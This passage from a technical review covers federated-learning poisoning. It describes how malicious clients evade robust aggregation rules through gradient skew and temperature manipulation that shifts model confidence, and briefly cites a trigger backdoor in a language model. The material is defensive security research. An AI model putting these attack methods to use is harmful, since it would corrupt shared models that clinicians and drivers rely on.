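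Under FLTrust, the outcome for a rare class depends on whether the server's root dataset includes it. If a class makes up 0.5% of the data, a random root dataset of 100 examples has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. A client that holds mostly this class may then get a low or zero trust score.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, lists the kind of data each rule assumes: IID for MultiKrum, non-IID for FoolsGold and either for FLTrust. The entry for FLTrust holds only if the root data represent all the clients.

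*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Even a filter that removes every malicious client and no others may leave an unbalanced mix of classes among the remaining clients. If those clients are weighted equally, the model reflects that imbalance.

In their experiments, Krum fell further behind FedAvg as the skew increased. They used 200 clients and divided the data as Cao and colleagues did, sending a share $q$ of each class's images to one group of clients. When 10% of clients used wrong labels, which does fairly little harm to plain averaging on MNIST, Krum's accuracy was 6.6 points below FedAvg's at $q = 0.6$ and 11.6 points below at $q = 0.9$. MultiKrum's deficit would probably be smaller than Krum's, but the same mechanism affects both.

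Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure on one class. In one run of *Federated Art Chase*, all ten clients labelled their circles as donuts, and the FedAvg model misclassified 97.8% of circles as donuts. Overall accuracy fell by less than ten points because circles were a tenth of the test set. If circles had been 1% of the test set, the same failure would have lowered overall accuracy by about one point, which is within the noise of many of the comparisons above.

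### When honest updates cluster away from their mean

In the example with ten clients, most of the honest updates are at 0, but the mean of all the honest updates is 0.3. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, report that real federated training produces the same pattern, which they call gradient skew. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with FedAvg on non-IID data from 100 honest clients and plotted the updates from six rounds. In each round, a dense group of updates lay to one side of the overall mean.

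The plots alone are modest evidence, because they show updates with a huge number of parameters in two dimensions, using a method that preserves which points are neighbours but can distort the distances between them. Attackers can also exploit the pattern, which is stronger evidence.

Many robust rules, including MultiKrum, treat a dense group of updates as a sign of honesty. If malicious updates join the dense group of honest ones, the group becomes denser and the rule's output shifts towards it. Honest clients outside the group then look like attackers.

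MultiKrum's worst-case guarantee offers no protection here, because it applies to any group of $n-f$ updates, honest or not. Suppose the attackers and the dense honest group together make up $n-f$ updates. Because these updates are close together, the guarantee requires any rule with a good coefficient to keep its output near their mean. The guarantee also limits the distance to the true honest mean, but much more loosely, because the full set of honest updates is more spread out.

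Liu and colleagues tested an attack based on this idea against MultiKrum and six other rules. On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum's accuracy was 47.6% to 59.4% under six older attacks and 42.9% under the new one. On a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, it was 52.7% to 68.2% under the older attacks and 27.2% under the new one. The new attack therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points more than the strongest older attack on CIFAR-10, and by about 25 points more on the ImageNet set.

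They did not test FoolsGold or FLTrust, so the accuracy of both under such an attack is unknown. Neither shares this weakness, because FoolsGold does not give a tight group of clients more weight and FLTrust does not compare clients' updates with one another.

### Learning the weights during training

Parsa and colleagues try to reduce the cost of filtering by learning how much weight each client should get. Their method, FedLAW, treats the clients' weights $a_i$ as unknowns alongside the model parameters $w$. If $F_i(w)$ is the loss on client $i$'s data, the server looks for

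$$\min_{w,\,a}\; \sum_i a_i F_i(w), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1, \qquad 0 \le a_i \le t$$

with at most $s$ of the weights above zero. The limit $s$ excludes suspicious clients, and the cap $t$ prevents a few clients from taking over. With $t = 1/s$, every remaining client must get exactly the same weight, which is ordinary filtering. A higher cap leaves room for unequal weights.

In each step, the server combines the clients' gradients using each client's current weight and sends out a trial model. The clients reply with their loss and gradient on the trial model. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the combined gradient and lowers the weights of clients with high losses. It then makes the actual update. Each step takes two exchanges with the clients, but the weights usually settle within 20 rounds and can be fixed from then on.

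The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of clients are malicious. Bulyan, a stricter variant of Krum, selects updates by Krum's scores and then, for each parameter, averages only the values closest to the median.

| Attack | $q$ | FedLAW | Bulyan | Krum | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.6 | 70.5 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 51.2 |
| Wrong labels | 0.9 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 16.0 | 41.2 |
| Reversed gradients | 0.6 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
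| Reversed gradients | 0.9 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Small shifts within the honest spread | 0.6 | 41.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 44.7 |
| Small shifts within the honest spread | 0.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 33.0 |

FedLAW leads by 3 to 8 points when the attackers use wrong labels or reverse their gradients. Against small shifts, it does worse than plain averaging (FedAvg), and Krum and Bulyan do no better than guessing. The gap is wider on MNIST at $q = 0.9$, where accuracy is 84% for FedAvg, 70% for FedLAW and 12% for Krum. Filters do badly here for the same reason as in MultiKrum's five-client example, where the rule kept the attacker and dropped an honest client.

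It is also unclear whether FedLAW helps clients with rare classes. Minimising the weighted loss favours clients with low losses, and a client with unusual data may well have a high loss. The cap spreads the weight across clients, but only per-class accuracy could show whether the rare classes benefit. Parsa and colleagues did not compare FedLAW with MultiKrum, FoolsGold or FLTrust, so we can't assume its lead over Krum and Bulyan extends to them.

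### Accuracy by setup

The table lists the main accuracy figures as percentages. The studies differ in models, numbers of clients and attacks, so only figures from the same source and dataset are comparable.

| Setting | Malicious clients | FedAvg | Krum | MultiKrum | FoolsGold | FLTrust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | None | 84 | 46 | – | – | 82 | Cao and colleagues |
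| CIFAR-10, non-IID, attack built against Krum | 20% | 76 | 10 | – | – | 82 | Cao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, IID | None | 86.5 | – | 81.6 | 85.2 | 80.2 | *XFED* |
| CIFAR-10, IID, most damaging attack on each rule | 20% | 10.0 | – | 59.1 | 31.7 | 70.8 | *XFED* |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, fixed wrong labels | 20% | – | – | 50.2 | 60.1 | – | Ashraf and colleagues |
| MNIST, non-IID, fixed wrong labels, root data from SVHN | 20% | – | – | 10.2 | 97.3 | 11.4 | Ashraf and colleagues |
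| Sketches, non-IID, pretrained model, backdoor | 30% | 97.3 | – | – | – | 97.5 | *Federated Art Chase* |

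## How can the training temperature change confidence but not accuracy?

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest logit, while confidence also depends on how far that logit lies above the others. Clients that train at an altered temperature widen or narrow this gap in the shared model, but mostly don't change which class has the highest logit.

### Logits that are right only after division

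Suppose a classifier has two classes, dog and cat, and some photographs are so blurred that the model can't tell them apart. Of these, 80% show dogs. Let $z$ be the dog logit minus the cat logit. With two classes, the softmax at temperature $T$ gives "dog" the probability

$$\sigma(z/T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood of the training labels. Averaged over the blurred photographs, its gradient with respect to $z$ is

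$$\frac{1}{T}\big(\sigma(z/T) - 0.8\big)$$

Training stops changing $z$ when this gradient is zero, which happens when $\sigma(z/T) = 0.8$, or $z = 1.39\,T$. At $T = 1$ the gap is 1.39 and the model is 80% confident, as it should be. At $T = 5$ the gap grows to 6.93. The confidence during training is still 80%, because the softmax divides the gap by 5. But people later use the model at temperature 1, where a gap of 6.93 gives a confidence of 99.9%. Training at $T = 0.2$ produces a gap of only 0.28, which gives a confidence of 57% at temperature 1.

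A model trained at temperature $T$ therefore learns logits that are correctly scaled after division by $T$. Without that division, the model is overconfident if $T$ is above 1 and underconfident if $T$ is below 1.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measured this effect while studying defensive distillation, a method meant to make image classifiers harder to fool. The method trains a network at a high temperature on the probabilities produced by an earlier network of the same size, then uses it at temperature 1. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a network trained at $T = 100$, or 83 times as much. This is close to the factor of about 100 that the theory predicts, although the sums varied a lot from image to image.

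*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used the same effect to protect text classifiers. A high training temperature brings the class probabilities closer together, so training pushes the logits further apart to compensate. The wider gaps make it harder for a small change of wording to flip the answer. Accuracy on film reviews was 87.6% at a training temperature of 200, compared with 88.6% at the ordinary temperature.

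The blurred photographs have a natural stopping point because their labels conflict. Most training images have one label each, and a large network can learn nearly all of them. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the temperature, so there is no finite gap at which training stops. Here the temperature sets how soon the push on the logits fades. Suppose the model already gets an image right with a gap of 2. Leaving aside the factor $1/T$, the push towards a wider gap is

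$$1 - \sigma(2/T)$$

This value is 0.12 at the ordinary temperature, 0.40 at $T = 5$ and 0.00005 at $T = 0.2$. A client training at $T = 5$ keeps widening a gap that an honest client would barely change, while a client training at $T = 0.2$ learns almost nothing from the image. Lee and colleagues explain their attack this way.

### Honest and malicious clients pulling on one model

In federated learning only some of the clients train at the altered temperature, and the shared model settles somewhere between what they want and what the honest clients want. To illustrate, suppose all clients hold the same mix of blurred photographs, a quarter of the clients are malicious, and the server uses FedAvg. Lee and colleagues also adjust the malicious clients' learning rate to keep their steps at an ordinary size, so the factor $1/T$ drops out. The pooled gradient vanishes when

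$$0.75\,\big(\sigma(z) - 0.8\big) + 0.25\,\big(\sigma(z/T) - 0.8\big) = 0$$

For $T = 5$, the solution is a gap of about 1.89, which gives a confidence of 87%. This is 7 points above the honest clients' target, so they push the gap down. The malicious clients divide the gap by 5 and get a probability of only 59%, which is 21 points below their target, so they push the gap up. The two pushes cancel because there are three times as many honest clients.

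| Training temperature of the malicious clients | Confidence if every client used it | Confidence if a quarter of clients use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86.9% |

In this illustration, the malicious quarter can change the shared model's confidence only within limits. Their softmax can't give "dog" a probability above 100%, so even an extremely low temperature leaves the shared model's confidence at 73.3% or higher. A very high temperature gives both classes a probability near 50%, and the shared model's confidence stays below 90%.

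More attackers can shift confidence further. When 10% of the clients are malicious, training temperatures of 0.2 and 5 give confidences of 77.8% and 82.5%. When 40% are malicious, the same temperatures give about 68% and 92%.

### Why the predicted class usually stays the same

In every row of the table the confidence in "dog" is above 50%, so the model answers "dog" each time. The same holds with more classes, at least in the ideal case. Suppose a share $m$ of the clients is malicious, and class $c$ is the right answer for a fraction $q_c$ of some group of inputs that the model can't tell apart. At the point where the pooled gradient vanishes,

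$$(1-m)\,p_c + m\,p_c^{(T)} = q_c \quad \text{for every class } c$$

For any one set of logits, both $p_c$ and $p_c^{(T)}$ are larger for a class with a higher logit. So the left-hand side ranks the classes in the same order as the logits, and the right-hand side ranks them by how often they are correct. The two rankings must agree, so the class that is most often correct keeps the highest logit, whatever the temperature and however many clients are malicious.

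A client that labels dogs as cats changes the $q_c$ themselves, and enough such clients change the top class. Clients that manipulate only the temperature train the model towards the same top class as the other clients, but with a different level of confidence.

Adjustments made after training show the same distinction. In *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025), clients jointly fitted corrections to a finished model's logits. Using a single temperature did not reduce accuracy. Corrections that also added a separate amount to each class's logit did reduce accuracy because they could change which class had the highest logit, and the loss was greater when clients' data were less similar.

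For training, the argument holds only in an ideal case where the clients' data have the same class mix, training runs until the gradient vanishes, and the model can set the logits of each group of inputs freely. A real network shares its parameters among all inputs, and its training stops earlier. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) found that the training temperature strongly affects how well a model does on new data, and attributed this to the course of training rather than the change in confidence. The temperature can therefore raise or lower accuracy too. *Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the 2026 paper, proposed training clients at temperatures below 1 as a legitimate way to cope with non-IID data.

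Very high temperatures do harm accuracy. They make the altered softmax give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, whatever the logits are. The gradient is then almost as large for an example the model already gets right as for one it gets wrong, so the client's training no longer focuses on the model's mistakes. Both Raina and colleagues and Lee and colleagues saw accuracy fall at the high end of the ranges they tested.

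Lee and colleagues also give a convergence theorem, which bounds the average squared gradient over the rounds. The bound includes terms for the noise of random batches and for the differences between clients, and it has the same form as the standard bound for honest federated training. The theorem doesn't prove that the attack leaves learning intact, because its derivation replaces the gradient of the malicious clients with an ordinary gradient, on the grounds that the two are approximately equal once the step size is corrected. If they were exactly equal, the malicious clients would be training honestly and confidence would not shift. The attack works through the difference between $p^{(T)}$ and $p$, which the derivation drops, so the case for unchanged accuracy rests on the experiments.

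### The shared model without a defence

Lee and colleagues first ran the attack against plain FedAvg for 100 rounds on non-IID data. Of the 50 clients, 13 were malicious. Five clients took part in each round, and each took five training steps on batches of 64 examples. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard image network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100. All figures are percentages averaged over five random seeds. Mean confidence is calculated from the other columns as accuracy minus signed ECE.

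| Dataset | Training temperature | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.40 | 86.12 | 5.29 | +5.28 |
| MNIST | 1 (no attack) | 91.57 | 88.51 | 3.11 | +3.06 |
| MNIST | 2 | 91.46 | 92.02 | 0.85 | −0.56 |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.09 | 96.10 | 5.02 | −5.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.27 | 60.55 | 7.72 | +7.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (no attack) | 68.55 | 69.39 | 1.56 | −0.84 |
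| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 68.63 | 74.63 | 6.01 | −6.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.63 | 81.06 | 13.46 | −13.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 35.41 | 38.34 | 11.62 | −2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 (no attack) | 36.24 | 51.83 | 15.59 | −15.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 37.20 | 61.42 | 24.22 | −24.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.57 | 75.75 | 38.19 | −38.18 |

Mean confidence rises with the training temperature on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 5 raises confidence by almost 12 points and lowers accuracy by 0.92 points, hardly more than the variation of 0.7 to 0.8 points between seeds. On CIFAR-100, confidence rises by 24 points and accuracy by 1.3. Across all the temperatures Lee and colleagues report for the three datasets, accuracy never changes by more than about 1.5 points.

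On MNIST, the calibration error first falls, from 3.11 to 0.85, when the malicious clients train at temperature 2. Without an attack, the model is underconfident, with 88.5% confidence and 91.6% accuracy. The attack raises its confidence by 3.5 points, which brings it very close to its accuracy. Higher temperatures make the model overconfident, and the calibration error rises again, to 2.78 at $T = 3$ and 5.02 at $T = 5$. Lee and colleagues caution that the lower calibration error does not guarantee a more reliable model. But the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score at $T = 2$ are the same as without an attack to two decimals, so by these measures the attack did no damage at that temperature.

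On CIFAR-100, by contrast, a low temperature improves calibration because it lowers the confidence of a model that is very overconfident to begin with. At $T = 0.25$ the ECE was 7.93, about half its value without an attack. To damage calibration, an attacker has to increase the model's existing overconfidence or underconfidence, or push far enough the other way to overshoot.

The CIFAR-100 results at the lowest temperature, $T = 0.2$, are too erratic to say much more. The signed ECE averaged −2.93 but varied by about 14 points between seeds, so some runs were probably overconfident and others underconfident. Most of the attacked runs varied more than those without an attack, likely because the number of malicious clients changes from round to round and the last few rounds probably strongly affect the final model's confidence.

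The effect of lowering the temperature is also limited, as in the two-class illustration. On MNIST, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the signed ECE by 1.7 points, and lowering it further to 0.2 added only half a point.

The most striking result, the rise in ECE from 15.59 to 38.19 on CIFAR-100, partly reflects how weak the model is. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the mean confidence of a model that is right 91% of the time can exceed its accuracy by at most 9 points. For the CIFAR-100 model, which was right on only 37% of the test images after 500 successive training steps, the limit is 63 points. Few people would deploy a model that inaccurate. An attacker would have less room to make a well-trained model overconfident and more room to make it underconfident.

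Lee and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%. Accuracy barely changed, but the shift in confidence was already visible at 10% and grew with the share, as in the two-class illustration. At 40%, the signed ECE was off by about 18 to 19 points, with the direction depending on the temperature.

Making the clients' data more skewed generally lowered accuracy, and it changed the unattacked model's calibration. Temperatures above 1 still made the model more confident than it otherwise would have been, and temperatures below 1 made it less confident. This matters because the argument about class order assumes IID data, which real clients don't have.

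### What a shifted confidence does to the people and systems that use it

The shift does harm where someone acts on the confidence. Lee and colleagues simulate a service that monitors heart patients remotely. A small network sorts heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, a public collection of recordings of irregular heart rhythms, and the service sends every prediction below a chosen confidence to a clinician. They count the correct predictions that it sends anyway (needless checks) and the wrong ones that it doesn't send (missed checks). With the threshold at 0.9, the counts were:

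| Malicious clients' training temperature | Effect on the model | Count | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Underconfident | Needless checks | 1,647 | 8,465 |
| 5 | Overconfident | Missed checks | 250 | 1,812 |

Needless checks rise about fivefold and missed checks about sevenfold. A missed check is any wrong prediction that skips review, whether or not the error is dangerous. Lee and colleagues state that accuracy stays largely unchanged in their case studies, but they give no accuracy figures for the heartbeat model, so extra errors might account for some of the extra missed checks. They also don't report how much the results vary between runs. The number of clients is uncertain too, because it is 10 in the text but 20 in the table of settings.

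The damage also depends on the fixed threshold. If the service instead sent the least confident fifth of its predictions for review, an attack that lowered or raised all confidences together would barely change the order of the cases, and the clinician would see much the same ones. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the attack preserves this order, so this is only a reasonable guess.

The second case is object detection for self-driving cars. The detector, DETR, proposes 100 possible objects per image and gives each one a probability of being no object. It keeps a proposal only if that probability is below a threshold. When the malicious clients trained at a temperature of 0.2, the detector gave empty regions too low a probability of being empty and filled the street scene with false boxes. At 5, it rejected nearly every proposal, including those for real objects. Because the threshold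 determines which proposals are kept, the attack changes which objects the system reports as well as its confidence in them.

The third case uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from its probabilities. Training at a temperature below 1 leaves these probabilities too flat, so unlikely words come up more often. In the one example that Lee and colleagues print, a passage about the start of the American Civil War turns into repetition and garbled symbols. One passage is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the effect is in the expected direction.

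### Attacks that change confidence through the input

Earlier attacks on confidence mostly altered the inputs to a trained model. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, alter each image to lower the model's confidence if its prediction is correct and raise it if the prediction is wrong. The changes can be smaller than those needed to cause a misclassification, because the image doesn't have to cross the boundary between two classes. Under their strongest attack on one network, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong.

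They give the example of a company that lends only to the applicants for whom its model predicts repayment with the highest confidence. An attacker who wants to ruin the company raises that confidence for applicants who will default, so the loans go to them. The model's accuracy stays the same, so a monitor that tracks accuracy doesn't detect the attack.

This attack scrambles the ranking of cases by confidence, so reviewing the least confident fifth would no longer help. In this respect it is more harmful than a uniform shift. But the attacker must know the right answer for each input to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence, and must also be able to alter the input.

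In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested several versions of the attack on a range of models. The table shows their results for a CIFAR-100 classifier, whose accuracy stayed at 88.1% under the attacks.

| Attack on the inputs | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Lower every confidence | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Raise every confidence | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Lower it for correct predictions, raise it for wrong ones | 50.2% | 60.6% |

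Raising confidence increased the ECE far less than lowering confidence did. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, a high temperature increased the ECE by far the most. Differences in accuracy explain much of the difference between the results. A model that is right 88% of the time can be overconfident by at most 12 percentage points, and the attack that raised confidence nearly reached that limit.

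These errors are larger than most of those from temperature manipulation, but they apply only to the altered images, and lowering the confidence typically took about 43 queries per image. Temperature manipulation affects every user and needs no queries, but the attacker must control the training software on many clients. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that on phones this may mean getting past the device's security.

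Some earlier attacks also acted during training. Obadinma and colleagues describe one from 2023 that adds poisoned training data to make a model highly confident around chosen inputs unlike anything it was meant to handle. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) plants a backdoor in a language model during fine-tuning that distorts its confidence when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Both affect selected inputs, whereas the 2026 attack is new because it shifts a federated model's confidence on ordinary inputs, with correct labels and no trigger.

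Federated systems are also vulnerable after training. Some report a range of likely answers instead of a single probability, and set the width of that range by asking clients how far off the model is on their own data. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers Byzantine clients that misreport these errors. Reporting very small errors makes the ranges too narrow, so they miss the truth too often, while reporting very large ones makes the ranges too wide to be useful. The model's parameters can be sound in both cases, so a rule that inspects only the training updates would not detect the attack.

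Defences against altered inputs already had a problem similar to the one that temperature manipulation poses for robust aggregation. According to *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), methods that effectively protect a model's accuracy don't sufficiently protect its calibration.

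## What happened when the three rules were tested against temperature manipulation?

None of the three rules kept the shared model's confidence steady. Lee and colleagues repeated their attack with FLTrust, FoolsGold and MultiKrum in place of FedAvg, and had the malicious clients train at temperatures of 0.2, 0.33, 1, 3 and 5. They don't name the dataset, but it was almost certainly CIFAR-10. Their chart shows accuracies between roughly 40% and 70%, while the undefended models scored about 91% on MNIST and about 36% on CIFAR-100.

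| Rule | Accuracy | Malicious clients train below temperature 1 | Malicious clients train above temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | About 68% | Underconfident | Overconfident |
| FLTrust | Much higher than with FoolsGold or MultiKrum | Strongly underconfident | Overconfident, but less than with FedAvg |
| FoolsGold | Below about 50% | Signed ECE rises | Signed ECE falls |
| MultiKrum | Below about 50% | Signed ECE rises | Signed ECE falls |

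Lee and colleagues conclude that the rules do not reliably stop the attack. The evidence is fairly direct for FoolsGold and MultiKrum, because the experiment compares each rule with itself at different temperatures, and the signed ECE moved in the same direction as under FedAvg. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how the rules compare with one another or how they would perform in a different federation.

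### Lost accuracy also moves the signed ECE

The signed ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, so a rule that lowers accuracy makes the model look more overconfident even if its confidence stays the same. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and a training temperature of 5, accuracy was 67.6% and mean confidence was 81.1%, which gives a signed ECE of about −13. If a rule lowered accuracy to 45% without changing confidence, the signed ECE would be −36.

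FoolsGold or MultiKrum probably produced a more overconfident model than FedAvg did. The chart's scale for signed ECE extends to −40, far beyond the −13 that FedAvg averaged at a temperature of 5 in the default CIFAR-10 setup, and FLTrust made the overconfidence milder. Users of such a model would be worse off than with no defence, but mainly because the model makes more mistakes.

At low training temperatures, the loss of accuracy hides the attack's effect on confidence. FedAvg's mean confidence at a temperature of 0.2 was 60.6%, which is too low for a model with 68% accuracy but too high for one with 45%. The malicious clients could therefore lower the model's confidence and still leave it overconfident. Reporting accuracy and mean confidence separately would have avoided this confusion.

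### The runs at temperature 1

At temperature 1, the 13 malicious clients train exactly as the honest ones do, so these runs show what each rule does to the model without an attack. Lee and colleagues chart these results but don't discuss them. They compare each rule with FedAvg, not with the same rule at temperature 1.

In the default CIFAR-10 setup, the attack changed FedAvg's accuracy by less than one point at these temperatures, so the attack is unlikely to explain an accuracy loss of nearly 20 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the rules discarding or shrinking too many useful updates.

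This matters a great deal for confidence, especially with FLTrust. Suppose FLTrust makes the model 6 points less confident whether or not anyone attacks. The signed ECE would be 6 points higher at every temperature, so the model would be less overconfident at high temperatures and more underconfident at low ones. Lee and colleagues describe this pattern, but it would not mean that FLTrust had weakened the attack. The table compares this case with one in which FLTrust halves the attack's effect at high temperatures. The FedAvg column contains the measured CIFAR-10 results, and the other two columns are invented.

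| Training temperature | FedAvg | FLTrust, if it always lowers confidence by 6 points | FLTrust, if it halves the effect of high temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +7.7 | +13.7 | +7.7 |
| 1 | −0.8 | +5.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −13.4 | −7.4 | −7.1 |

At a temperature of 5 the two cases are almost identical. To tell them apart, one has to subtract the rule's own result at temperature 1:

$$\text{effect of the attack} = \text{sECE}(T) - \text{sECE}(1)$$

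In the first case, the effect at $T = 5$ is −7.4 − 5.2 = −12.6, the same as with FedAvg. In the second, it is −7.1 + 0.8 = −6.3. FLTrust therefore partly reduces overconfidence in the finished model, but this doesn't establish that it partly blocks the attack.

Small differences between the rules could also be due to chance. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the signed ECE varied by 3 to 4 points between random seeds at the two extreme temperatures.

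### What "recommended settings" leaves open

Lee and colleagues say they ran the defences with recommended settings, but they don't state MultiKrum's $f$ or $m$, or the size of FLTrust's root dataset.

With five updates and $f = 1$, the usual versions of MultiKrum average either two updates or four. The speed estimate for training without attackers, $\sqrt{m/n}$, implies that averaging two of five gives about 63% of plain averaging's speed, so after 100 rounds the model would be roughly where FedAvg is after 63. Some of MultiKrum's accuracy loss may therefore come from unfinished training, and a longer run would show whether this is so. A run of FedAvg with only two clients per round would also show how much accuracy the server loses just by using fewer updates.

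If the server instead used $f = 2$, the original formula would score each update by its distance to a single neighbour, since $n - f - 2 = 1$. Any two updates that were close together would then get low scores, however far they were from the other three.

It isn't clear which version of FoolsGold counts as recommended. Fung and colleagues published it with update histories and feature weighting but mostly tested it without them. Their formula also sums the clients' updates, so if all five clients get full weight, the step is five times as long as a plain average. At a learning rate that suits FedAvg, steps that long could damage accuracy by themselves. Lee and colleagues don't say whether their version sums or averages the updates.

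This uncertainty matters because FoolsGold lost much more accuracy here than in the *XFED* tests on CIFAR-10, where it lost only 1.3 points with 50 clients and no attack. The *XFED* clients had IID data and Lee and colleagues' clients did not, which may explain part of the difference, but an unsuitable setting could explain it too.

FLTrust's root dataset was probably adequate, since the model kept much of its accuracy. The dataset's size and mix of classes could still affect the model's confidence, because the server computes its update on that dataset and uses the update to set both the clients' weights and the length of every step.

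### Five clients out of fifty

In their default setup, Lee and colleagues have the server draw 5 of the 50 clients at random in each round, and 13 of the 50 are malicious. If the defence test used the same numbers, the chance that a round includes exactly $k$ malicious clients is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{13}{k}\binom{37}{5-k}}{\binom{50}{5}}$$

| Malicious clients in the round | Chance | Within Krum's original condition? | Within MultiKrum's 2026 condition? |
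|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 40.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 28.6% | No | Yes, if $f = 2$ |
| 3 | 9.0% | No | No |
| 4 | 1.2% | No | No |
| 5 | 0.06% | No | No |

Krum's original condition, $n \ge 2f + 3$, allows only one malicious client among five, so a guarantee that rests on it would not cover the roughly 39% of rounds with two or more. The 2026 theorem for MultiKrum by Bareilles and colleagues requires only $n > 2f$, which allows two malicious clients, but its bound is much looser. About 10% of rounds have a malicious majority, and no rule that only compares the updates can offer a guarantee for those rounds.

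A run of 100 rounds contains about ten of these rounds on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 50,000. In roughly 42% of runs, at least one falls within the last five rounds, when it affects the finished model most directly.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied this problem. They show that a server which samples too few clients will, with high probability, draw a malicious majority in some rounds, and they give a sample size that is large enough to avoid it. For $T$ rounds, a malicious share $q$ and a desired probability $p$ of never drawing a majority, it is

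$$\hat{n} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}$$

With $T = 100$, $q = 0.26$ and $p = 0.99$, the formula gives 83 clients per round. There are only 50, so the server would have to use all of them every time. The formula is conservative for such a small federation, because the 13 malicious clients can never be a majority among 27 or more, and 29 clients per round would always meet Krum's original condition.

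Allouah and colleagues also saw the problem in practice when they trained a model to read handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. They used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, and training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

A malicious majority does less damage in the temperature experiment, because the malicious clients still train on correct labels and their updates still help the model learn to classify. But MultiKrum relies on an honest majority, so when most of the clients drawn for a round are malicious, it may average mostly malicious updates. FLTrust depends less on which clients are drawn, since it compares each client's update with the server's own, but it can still only average updates from those clients.

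Such large swings in the share of malicious clients would be rare in real federations. If a server samples a thousand phones from a population with 26% malicious clients, the sample will nearly always be between 23% and 29% malicious. In a federation of hospitals or banks, most clients take part in every round, so the malicious share hardly varies. Sampling five clients from fifty reduces the computation an experiment needs, but it makes the test unusually hard for MultiKrum.

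### FoolsGold with few updates to compare

The same draw also makes detection harder for FoolsGold, which identifies malicious clients by their similarity to one another. If the server compares only the clients in the current round, FoolsGold needs at least two malicious clients in that round. The other 61% of rounds have fewer than two, including 41% of all rounds that have exactly one, which is FoolsGold's weakest case. In one test of that case by Fung and colleagues, on network traffic data, FoolsGold penalised an honest client for appearing to collude with the attacker.

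The server could instead compare each client with the stored histories of absent clients. Fung and colleagues didn't need to consider this because every client took part in every round of their tests. Lee and colleagues don't say which comparison they used.

Either way, the histories are short, because each client has a one in ten chance of being in any given round and so appears about ten times in 100 rounds. Averaged over these appearances, a client's history contains about six updates, including the current one. On average, a given pair of clients appears in the same round less than once per run.

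Short histories make it harder for FoolsGold to separate a shared direction from noise. If two sybils send updates whose random part is three times as long as the shared part, the similarity of their histories after $r$ updates each is about $r/(r+9)$, which is 0.40 after six updates, 0.53 after ten and 0.92 after a hundred. Clients in the original digit tests sent 3,000 updates each. However, FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks in those tests without using the histories, so short histories alone don't make it fail, but they matter when the sybils' updates within a single round resemble each other only weakly.

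A test with all 50 clients in every round would remove most of these difficulties. Krum's original condition would allow up to 23 malicious clients, well above the 13 present, and FoolsGold would receive up to 100 updates from each malicious client. If confidence still moved as much, sampling could no longer explain the failure. The existing experiment shows only that the three rules failed in one small federation with partly unknown settings.

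### Code and later tests

Lee and colleagues promise to release their code, including the defences they tested. The code would answer the questions about $f$, $m$, the root dataset and the version of FoolsGold, but the February 2026 version of their paper contains no link to it.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated these results or tested the three rules against temperature manipulation in a different setup. The closest later work is *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (May 2026), in which malicious clients misreport errors after training but do not change their training temperature.

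## Why do the rules let the confidence shift through?

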